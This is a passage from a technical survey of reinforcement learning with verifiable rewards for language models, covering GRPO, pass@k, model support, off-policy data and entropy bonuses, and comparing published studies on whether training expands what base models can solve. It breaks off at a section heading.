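# Exploration bonuses and off-policy data as ways beyond a base model's distribution in reinforcement learning for language models

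## What lies outside a base model's distribution, and why ordinary training rarely reaches it

In reinforcement learning, a large language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually the model learns only from its own answers, so a correct solution that it almost never produces almost never earns a reward, and training does little to make it more common. One family of techniques adds an exploration bonus to the reward or the training loss to favour varied, uncertain or novel answers. Another uses off-policy data, which are answers from another source, such as a stronger model or a human solver, that the trainer mixes with the model's own.

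The case for exploration bonuses and off-policy data depends on what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Large-scale training on problems with checkable answers drove the progress of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and many researchers expected it to work as it had in Atari games and Go, where programs found new strategies on their own. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts. The phrase "could already solve" is hard to define, and most of the disagreement is about what it means.

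### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response y of T tokens gives the probability of that response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

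For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over responses. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and the model that reinforcement learning starts from is the base model, written q. The base model may be only pretrained, or it may already be fine-tuned. Yue and colleagues start from pretrained models for mathematics and mostly from instruction-tuned ones for coding and visual reasoning, because open-source projects do the same.

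Any single long response is improbable. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact response about once in 38,000 samples. The model can still answer correctly often, because a correct solution can be worded in a great many ways. The relevant quantity is therefore p, the total probability of all correct responses to a question. Below, "a solution of probability one in a million" means that p is one in a million.

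### The training loop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares the final answer with a known one, or runs unit tests on code, and returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, which is the average over the training questions of p, the probability of a correct response. At each training step, the policy samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to each question, the verifier scores them, and an update raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the incorrect ones.

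Most of the methods in this field build on one version of the update, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well a response will do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

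$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. Its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities, and its size determines how strongly.

If eight rollouts in a GRPO group of 16 are right, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is right, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242 (dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025)). The one success then gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. The bias helps with discovering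 rare solutions, since GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success if one is sampled.

The full objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{m}\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

Each token t of rollout i contributes one value m, and the bar stands for an average over the tokens of each rollout and then over the G rollouts. Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push a good token's ratio above 1 + ε or a bad token's below 1 − ε. The term with β, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference, usually the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y)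 log(π(y)/q(y)), which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, notes that GRPO adds this term directly to the loss, where other methods subtract it from the reward. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

### When every rollout fails

Suppose all 16 rollouts are wrong. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. So is the standard deviation, which would leave 0/0. In practice implementations add a tiny constant to stabilise the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, and the advantages come out as exactly zero. The group has used up the computation of 16 rollouts and the reward has taught the policy nothing about the question.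 If β is above zero, the only force left is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. (A group in which every rollout succeeds is just as silent, but there the policy has little left to learn.)

*Part I* credits the group normalisation with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. That holds for groups with at least one success in them. How often such groups occur depends on p, and the numbers fall off quickly:

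| Chance that one rollout is correct | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Groups needed, on average, to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

No training run samples 62,500 groups for one question. A run that visits each question 20 times draws 320 rollouts for it, and the chance that any of them contains the one-in-a-million solution is about 0.03%. Across 10,000 questions of that difficulty, the model would solve about three at least once during training.

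A rare solution is much easier to reinforce when its rarity is spread over many fairly likely tokens than when it comes from one unlikely token. With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, training on a single success stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth. If one unlikely token makes the solution rare, the next success is still about 52,000 groups away. If the rarity is spread over twenty tokens, each can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the whole response 38 times more likely.

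### Two meanings of "support"

The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. It is tempting to say that ordinary training fails on a question because the solution lies outside the base model's support. Taken literally this is almost always false. A language model turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

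and an exponential is never zero. Every token gets some probability at every step, hence so does every response that the length limit permits. The exact support of the base model contains every correct proof and every working program that fits, along with all the gibberish. Yue and colleagues concede the point in a caveat: with an astronomically large number of samples, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would hit on a correct chain of reasoning.

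Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore distinguish exact support from what a model produces in practice. They count a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of a stated number of sampled responses passes the verifier. They then compare a base model with its trained successor and sort the questions into four groups: those solved by both models, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither.

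The usual measure of this kind of access is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a question with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over questions. Code-generation research used the metric first. Yue and colleagues extended it to every task with a verifier, reasoning that raising k from 1 to a high value shifts the measurement from what a model typically does to what it can do at all.

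Both notions depend heavily on the number of samples drawn. One of Wu and colleagues' test tasks is to calculate probabilities in dice games. On this task, a small base model with 1.5 billion parameters has a pass@k of zero up to four samples, 2% at 8, 36% at 256, 48% at 1,024 and 100% at 8,192. Anyone who stopped at four samples would have concluded that all of these questions were outside the model's reach.

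Even a large number of samples without a success is weak evidence that a solution lies outside the model's distribution. If 8,192 samples contain no success, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success probability p is about 1 in 2,700. A model that solves a question once in 5,000 tries would still fail on all 8,192 about one time in five. At a success rate of one in a million, the chance of any success is less than 1%, so an experiment of this size can't distinguish a one-in-a-million solution from a one-in-a-trillion one. The distinction hardly matters for training, since neither solution will appear in a training run, but it matters a good deal for claims that a method created an ability from nothing.

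Lucky answers cause errors in the other direction. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics contest commonly used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would pass one question in a thousand per attempt and about 64% of questions at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked by hand how much this inflates their figures. Of the 25 hardest problems that a base model still solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 had at least one correct answer backed by a correct chain of reasoning. The same was true of five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, with one ambiguous case left out. Guessing therefore accounts for little of what they measured, though the AIME sample is tiny. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own counts, a verifier that occasionally accepts a wrong answer can shift the observed support when the number of samples is large.

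Sampling settings also affect which solutions can appear. Both teams sample with a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer, and with a "top-p" cutoff of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. The discarded tokens have a probability of exactly zero in the sampler, though not in the model, so a solution that needs one of them will not appear at any k. Empirical support therefore depends on the sampling settings and budget as well as the model, and a comparison between two models is fair only if the settings and budget match.

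### What ideal training would do

It helps to know what RLVR would achieve if sampling were no obstacle. Suppose the trainer could evaluate every possible response and then choose the best distribution outright, trading reward against the KL penalty. For one question, the problem is to choose π so as to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

while the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives R(y) − β(log(π(y)/q(y)) + 1) − λ = 0. Solving for π(y) yields

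$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = (1-p) + p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

Wu and colleagues derive this result in their appendix. Since R is either 1 or 0, every correct response has its base probability multiplied by e^{1/β}/Z, and every wrong response by 1/Z. A response with base probability zero would therefore stay at zero, so the exact support doesn't change. The proportions among correct responses don't change either, so if one method of proof was a thousand times rarer than another before training, it is still a thousand times rarer afterwards. As β goes to zero, the probability of wrong responses goes to zero, leaving the base model's own distribution over correct responses, rescaled to sum to one.

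None of this prevents a rare success from becoming common. If p is one in a million, the ideal policy with β = 1 solves the question 2.7 times in a million, which is still too rare to help. With β = 0.1, the factor e^{10} is about 22,000 and the success rate rises to 2.2%, so more than a quarter of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct one. With β = 0.05, the success rate is 99.8%. The exact support is the same in all three cases.

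The formula also shows that p never falls for any question that has a training reward, so the ideal update cannot lower pass@k at any k. In later measurements, real training does lose questions that the base model could solve. These losses must come from the ways real training differs from the ideal, which are finite samples, a finite number of steps, and parameters shared across many questions. The gap is widest where discovery matters, because the ideal update accounts for the reward of a one-in-a-million response without sampling it, whereas GRPO has to sample the response first.

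### A theorem about support, and its disappearance

An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* made a stronger claim. Its appendix contained a support-preservation theorem, according to which RLVR can never give probability to a response that had none under the base model, so the trained policy's support lies within that of q. The argument is that the policy starts out equal to the base model and updates use only responses sampled from the policy. A response with zero probability is never sampled, so it contributes nothing to any update and its probability stays at zero throughout training.

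One of the theorem's two weaknesses is that it applies only to responses with a probability of exactly zero. A softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so the support contains every response both before and after training, and the theorem is vacuously true.

The other is the assumption that a response nobody sampled cannot gain probability. This fails even in a toy model with three possible responses. Suppose A is a wrong response with probability 0.6, B is a correct one with probability just under 0.4, and C is a different correct one with probability one in a million. If an update lowers only A's score until its probability is 0.3, the softmax divides the freed 0.3 between B and C in proportion to their probabilities. C's probability rises by 75%, although C was never sampled. In a real network the effect is far less tidy, because all responses to all prompts depend on the same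 parameters. Yue and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. These models also beat their base models at k = 1 on other benchmarks, such as university-level science questions and olympiad problems. Correct responses to those questions gained probability on average, although the training had never sampled any of them. This falsifies the assumption but doesn't show how far the effect reaches, since a gain in average accuracy can come entirely from responses that were already fairly common.

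The earlier appendix included a second version that was meant to cover real models. In it, "outside the support" means having a probability below some small ε (unrelated to the clipping range). If updates learn only from wrong samples, K updates with step size η can make a response of T tokens at most e^{2ηTK} times as likely as it was. The appendix concluded that a negligible probability stays negligible because it can grow only by a finite factor. That is correct in the limit as ε goes to zero, but it is no use for any fixed ε. With 1,000 tokens, 500 updates and a step size of 0.00001, the allowed factor is about 22,000. With a step size of 0.0001, it is e^{100}, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

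Two further statements in that appendix contradict the reweighting formula they rely on. The first is that the update always lowers the entropy of the responses, a measure of how spread out they are. But if a base model puts 99% on one wrong answer and 1% on the right one, reweighting can bring both to 50%, which raises the entropy. The second is that the total probability of correct responses can fall, which the formula rules out.

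The current version of the paper no longer contains the support-preservation theorem. Its appendix has the reweighting result and an upper bound on how likely success could still be after 8,192 failures, and its main claim is now empirical and concerns trained models and stated budgets. This is a better claim because only experiments can show how much updates on other responses raise the probability of a solution that is never sampled, and such a solution gets no direct reinforcement.

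### On-policy data, off-policy data and the importance ratio

If the policy does not produce the needed responses, training can take them from elsewhere. Responses sampled from the current policy are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy data. Yue and colleagues describe the class of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO as learning only from on-policy samples. However, even plain GRPO often makes several updates on each batch it samples, and after the first update the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model.

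The standard correction is the importance ratio, the probability of a response or token under the current policy divided by its probability under the source μ that produced it. It rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

An average over the policy's responses equals an average over the source's responses, with each response weighted by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source. This holds as long as the source gives some probability to everything the policy might produce. The ρ in the GRPO objective is this ratio for a single token, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that weighting the advantages by it approximates an update on fresh rollouts. When the source is the policy from a few steps earlier, the ratios stay near 1 and the correction is small.

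Suppose a stronger model solves a question with a certain response half of the time, and the policy would write that response once in a million samples. The importance ratio, which is the policy's probability divided by the stronger model's, is 0.000002. An exactly corrected update would give the response almost no weight, because the correction reproduces, on average, what on-policy training would have done, and on-policy training would almost never have sampled that response. (Ratios far above 1 cause a different problem by making updates erratic.) Training the policy on responses outside its reach therefore requires departing from the exact correction, and off-policy methods differ largely in where and how much they depart from it.

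Exploration bonuses are meant to change which responses the policy samples, but the responses still come from the policy. A bonus can only reward a response that has been sampled, so reaching a rare response still requires a chain of less rare ones leading towards it.

These methods differ in four ways. The first is the source of the new responses, which can be the policy itself under some added pressure, a stronger model, a human, or a dataset assembled beforehand. The second is how those responses enter the update: through the reward, through the loss, as complete rollouts in a GRPO group, or as examples to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. The third is whether coverage grows, meaning that the trained model solves questions at a large k that the base model failed at the same k and with the same sampling settings. The fourth is how much the method destabilizes training and opens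 new ways to hack the reward, where a policy earns its reward through an error in the verifier instead of a correct solution.

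## Ordinary on-policy training: what it gained and lost

Plain GRPO and its close relatives sample every response from the current policy and reward only correctness. Their results are the baseline that an exploration bonus or off-policy data must beat to be worth adding. Ordinary training does very well when the model gets a single attempt at each question. Results are mixed for the number of questions a model can solve at least once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the largest comparison found that this number fell after training.

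### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO. They added two models known for high AIME scores (Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B), two coding models and one that reasons about images. They sampled 128 responses per question on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC contests. To reduce noise, they drew n responses to a question, counted the c correct ones, and estimated pass@k as

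$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that k responses picked from the n include a correct one. At the largest budget k equals n, so each question simply counts as solved or unsolved. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and one borderline question moves the score by 3.3 points.

At k = 1 the trained models were ahead, by nearly 30 points in the AIME tests of Oat-Zero and DAPO. The base models' scores rose faster as k increased, and overtook the trained models' scores at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

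The trained models solved few problems that their starting models could not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model could not, but failed on four that its starting model could solve.

Lucky answers don't explain the crossing. The hand checks found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. Results for the trained model were similar, with sound reasoning on 23 of 25 GSM8K problems and four of six AIME problems. For the AIME check, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that looked guessable, meaning those the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The curves on the remaining 18 problems looked much the same.

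Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, on weaker evidence, that all the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model. They sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from both the base model and a trained model, and measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, like the base model's own more typical responses. Two problems are too few to tell us much about the rare questions that only a trained model solves.

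They trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
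| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On held-out problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems within 256 attempts than it had at the start.

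Yue and colleagues' summary, that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k, is too strong for short runs. In their comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models still beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 samples, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three also beat it on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. The GRPO scores in that comparison are identical to those at step 150, so it probably captures an early stage of training.

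Raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, though the base model still scored higher and the run lasted only 220 steps. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model.

### Questions gained and questions lost

A model that learns to solve ten questions and stops solving ten others has the same pass@k as before. Wu and colleagues therefore counted the individual questions that eight trained models had gained or lost relative to the models they started from. Their main case is ProRL, a recipe for very long GRPO runs. NVIDIA researchers applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The recipe has several measures to keep the policy from narrowing too early, including a KL penalty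 whose reference the trainers periodically reset to a newer version of the policy.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
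| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (visual mathematics only) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but the evidence for net loss is strong for the small ProRL models and weak for some of the others. If two models both solve a question about once in 8,192 samples, an experiment that draws 8,192 samples from each will count the question as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. Chance therefore adds about equally to both columns. It can't produce a split of 175 losses to 48 gains, and it is an unlikely explanation for Skywork's 86 to 26. It could easily produce 23 to 16 or 4 to 3, and even OLMo's 104 to 83 could be due to chance.

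The counts of gained and lost questions also depend on how many the base model could already solve. The base model behind ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. After training, the model no longer solved 6.8% of those, but it did solve 5.7% of the 841 that the base model had missed. In mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% of the solved questions and gained 6.6% of the unsolved ones. Coverage in mathematics still shrank, because the base model had solved ten times as many questions as it had missed.

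Verifier errors are a more serious worry. At 8,192 samples per question, a verifier that wrongly accepts one response in 10,000 gives an unsolvable question a 56% chance of counting as solved. Such errors probably favour the base model, because its final answers are more varied. SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, is a likely example. ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 26 questions there and gained three, and the base model may have answered some of those 26 correctly only by guessing. Programming problems are much harder to pass by guessing, yet the same model lost 37 and gained 16 on the three coding benchmarks, so guessing may inflate the total loss but doesn't account for all of it.

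Wu and colleagues also tracked a training run, using the ProRL base model and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained five and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose above the starting level partway through and ended below it. Together with Yue and colleagues' run, this suggests that stopping earlier would keep much of the coverage but result in somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy.

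### Where ProRL stays ahead

According to Wu and colleagues' summary, *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), argues that coverage shrinks only in specialised domains where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. Liu and three co-authors also worked on Wu and colleagues' paper.

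The totals in the table above leave out the tasks that matter most to this argument. They come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles on which ProRL trained. Wu and colleagues report pass@k curves for 15 of these tasks, with a focus on those that the ProRL paper had singled out as hard for the base model. On nine, both models reach 100%. On three, ProRL is still ahead at the largest budget, and on three it falls behind. Seven of them show the range:

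| Task | One sample, base / ProRL | Largest budget | At that budget, base / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| dice | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% / 4% | 2,048 | 57% / 68% |
| boxnet | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 35% / 49% |
| leg_counting | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |
| family_relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |
| power_function | 47% / 62% | 1,024 | 100% / 90% |

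On the dice task, ProRL reaches 100% within 32 samples instead of 8,192. This does not count as an expansion under the definition of empirical support, but cutting the number of samples by a factor of about 250 can be very useful to anyone who has to pay for them.

The three tasks on which ProRL stays ahead are not equally convincing. On the graph-colouring task, the base model went from 41% at 1,024 samples to 90% at 4,096, and a somewhat larger budget would probably have closed the gap. Boxnet is much better evidence, because ProRL's lead was about 15 points at both 2,048 and 16,384 samples. The base model may catch up eventually, but the curve gives no sign that it will soon.

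Formatting could explain part of any such lead. The base model often wrote answers in a form that the verifier rejected, such as a fraction in LaTeX or a row of digits without spaces, whereas ProRL had learned the expected form in training. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the answer extraction more tolerant before comparing the models, so formatting is less likely to explain the remaining gaps, but they still list ProRL's more reliable formatting as one possible cause.

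Their other hypothesis is that training makes partly reliable steps more reliable, so that the model can chain them into a complete solution. If a puzzle takes 20 steps and the chance of getting each one right rises from 70% to 95%, the success rate goes from about one in 1,250 attempts to more than one in three.

The tasks on which ProRL falls behind show this narrowing. On leg_counting, for example, the trained model solves 30% of the questions with two samples per question and still 30% with 1,024, because it keeps failing on the same ones.

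### The case from curriculum training

Some researchers defend reinforcement learning by questioning the metric. According to Wu and colleagues, Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@k doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, and that training looks better under a stricter version that requires both the answer and the chain of reasoning to be correct. This is a fair objection to any metric based on final answers. Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand and found that the base model's was sound about as often as the trained model's. That doesn't support the objection, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

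Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim that their method actually expands the model's reasoning capacity. It first draws 256 samples per training problem to find which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then writes detailed solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the model learns to imitate these solutions. Finally, GRPO trains the model on problems of varied difficulty, chosen to include enough that it can already sometimes solve. The cycle runs three times.

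Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses, the reverse of the ProRL count, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

Cai and colleagues' result isn't evidence about on-policy training alone, because each round begins with a teacher's solutions. Imitating a stronger model widened coverage by itself in Yue and colleagues' tests, and Cai and colleagues don't report results for fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. "Unsolved" is also a weaker criterion here than in Wu and colleagues' counts, because a problem with no success in 256 samples could still have a success rate of about 1%, which is high enough for ordinary GRPO to find a solution.

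The baselines are also suspiciously low. In Cai and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solves 10% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. With the same number of attempts, Wu and colleagues measured 70% for a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of the size. A tight limit on response length would explain the difference, because these models often write more than 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem, but Cai and colleagues don't report a limit. If the base models' responses were cut off, some of the "new" solutions may just be shorter versions of ones the base models couldn't finish. Cai and colleagues also give two different single-attempt MATH500 scores for the same trained model, 63.9% and 46.1%.

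Cai and colleagues' control runs are more relevant to the baseline because they used plain reinforcement learning without a teacher. Pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The average change was −0.5 points. Qwen3-8B gained on all three benchmarks, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10 to 18 points on each. The doubts about the low baselines apply here too, but the spread suggests the result depends heavily on the starting model.

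### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues report that their conclusion also held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, which they describe as a purely RLVR-trained model with near-frontier reasoning. Their summary in the slides is more cautious than the one in the paper. They write that current RLVR "in the open-source community" may not yet have had its AlphaGo moment, meaning the discovery of a strategy that nobody had put into the system.

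Impressive results from the strongest commercial models don't by themselves show whether reinforcement learning took those models beyond what their base models could do. A model that solves an open mathematical problem may have learned the approach through reinforcement learning, or its base model may have been able to find it once in 10,000 attempts. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the training method and seeing a large number of samples from the base model on the same problem with the same settings, and developers don't always publish these.

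### How one verifier can close off another task

Training on one task can also change what the model can learn next. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either mathematics or instruction following. The instruction verifier accepts a response only if it meets every explicit constraint, such as length, format and required keywords. After training, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the task the model had not trained on.

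Mathematics training raised the models' average accuracy at following instructions but reduced the share of prompts they got right at least once in 32 attempts. On both models and both instruction benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 1.6 to 7.9 points and pass@32 fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points. Success rates on prompts that the models had sometimes got right moved towards 0% or 100%.

Instruction training did more damage in the other direction, lowering pass@k on AIME at every budget from 4 to 32 samples. This hampered later mathematics training. When Wei and colleagues switched an instruction-trained model to mathematics, 65.6% of the prompts had no success in 32 samples and 33.6% had a mixture of successes and failures. After 20 steps, the mixed share had fallen to 1.6%. Most of those prompts were now reliably solved, but 50.8% of all prompts still had no success. GRPO learns only from mixed groups,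 so it had almost nothing left to learn from.

Much of the cause lies in the first few words of the response. After mathematics training, the most likely first word on an AIME problem was a word like "Alright" or "To", which leads into step-by-step work. After instruction training it was "Answer", and the model tended to state a result before deriving it. The openings preferred after instruction training had average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% in the base models. On-policy training can evidently make a rare choice dominant when it is a single token that still appears once in a few hundred samples.

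The mathematical ability had not disappeared. When Wei and colleagues forced the instruction-trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening, pass@32 rose on both AIME and MATH-500 without any retraining. In the reverse test, forcing a direct-answer opening hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but left Qwen2.5-Math-7B unharmed or slightly better. The study has only one training run per configuration. It also uses only 32 samples per problem, so some of the missing successes might reappear with a few hundred. They would still be missing from a typical GRPO group, which has fewer than 32 samples.

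Attempts to prevent the damage only partly worked. For models that learned mathematics first, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve most of that skill also gave the smallest gains in instruction following. Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model on 50 correct mathematics responses with step-by-step openings before the instruction training. In the best of these runs, only 3% of AIME responses opened with a direct answer after 70 steps, but all of them did by step 100.

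## Entropy terms: keeping the model's choices varied

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and ordinary training narrows the range of those responses. The oldest remedy is to reward the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, regardless of which tokens they are.

### Entropy and the bonus

The entropy of the policy's distribution over the next token v is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

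Entropy, H, is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, e^H is the effective number of options. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which corresponds to two options. A 90/10 choice has an entropy of 0.33, or about 1.4 options. An even choice among 150,000 tokens, a realistic vocabulary size, has an entropy of 11.9. Researchers usually report the average entropy over all steps of many responses and call it token entropy or policy entropy.

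An entropy bonus adds this average to the training objective with a coefficient α:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \alpha\,\overline{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

Such bonuses have long been common in reinforcement learning, where, as Taricco notes in a review of the subject, they encourage exploration and smooth the policy's improvement. To see what the bonus does to a language model, take its derivative with respect to a token's raw score z:

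$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\,\big(\log\pi(v) + H\big)$$

The bonus raises the score of any token with a probability below e^{−H} and lowers the score of any token with a probability above it. It does not depend on what the token means or whether the response was correct.

The KL divergence of π from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus H, so the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with that uniform distribution, instead of the base model, as the reference. Random play is a tolerable place to start exploring in a video game with 18 joystick actions, but a language model that picks tokens at random produces gibberish.

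The size of the vocabulary also makes α hard to set. Suppose that at some step one token is worth Δ more in expected reward than each of the other 149,999. The distribution that best trades reward against the bonus gives each token a probability proportional to e^{value/α}. If Δ is 20 times α, the inferior tokens together get 0.03% of the probability. If Δ is only 10 times α, they get 87%. Because Δ is much larger at some steps in a solution than at others, a coefficient that is harmless at one step can give most of the probability to inferior tokens at another.

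### Why entropy collapses

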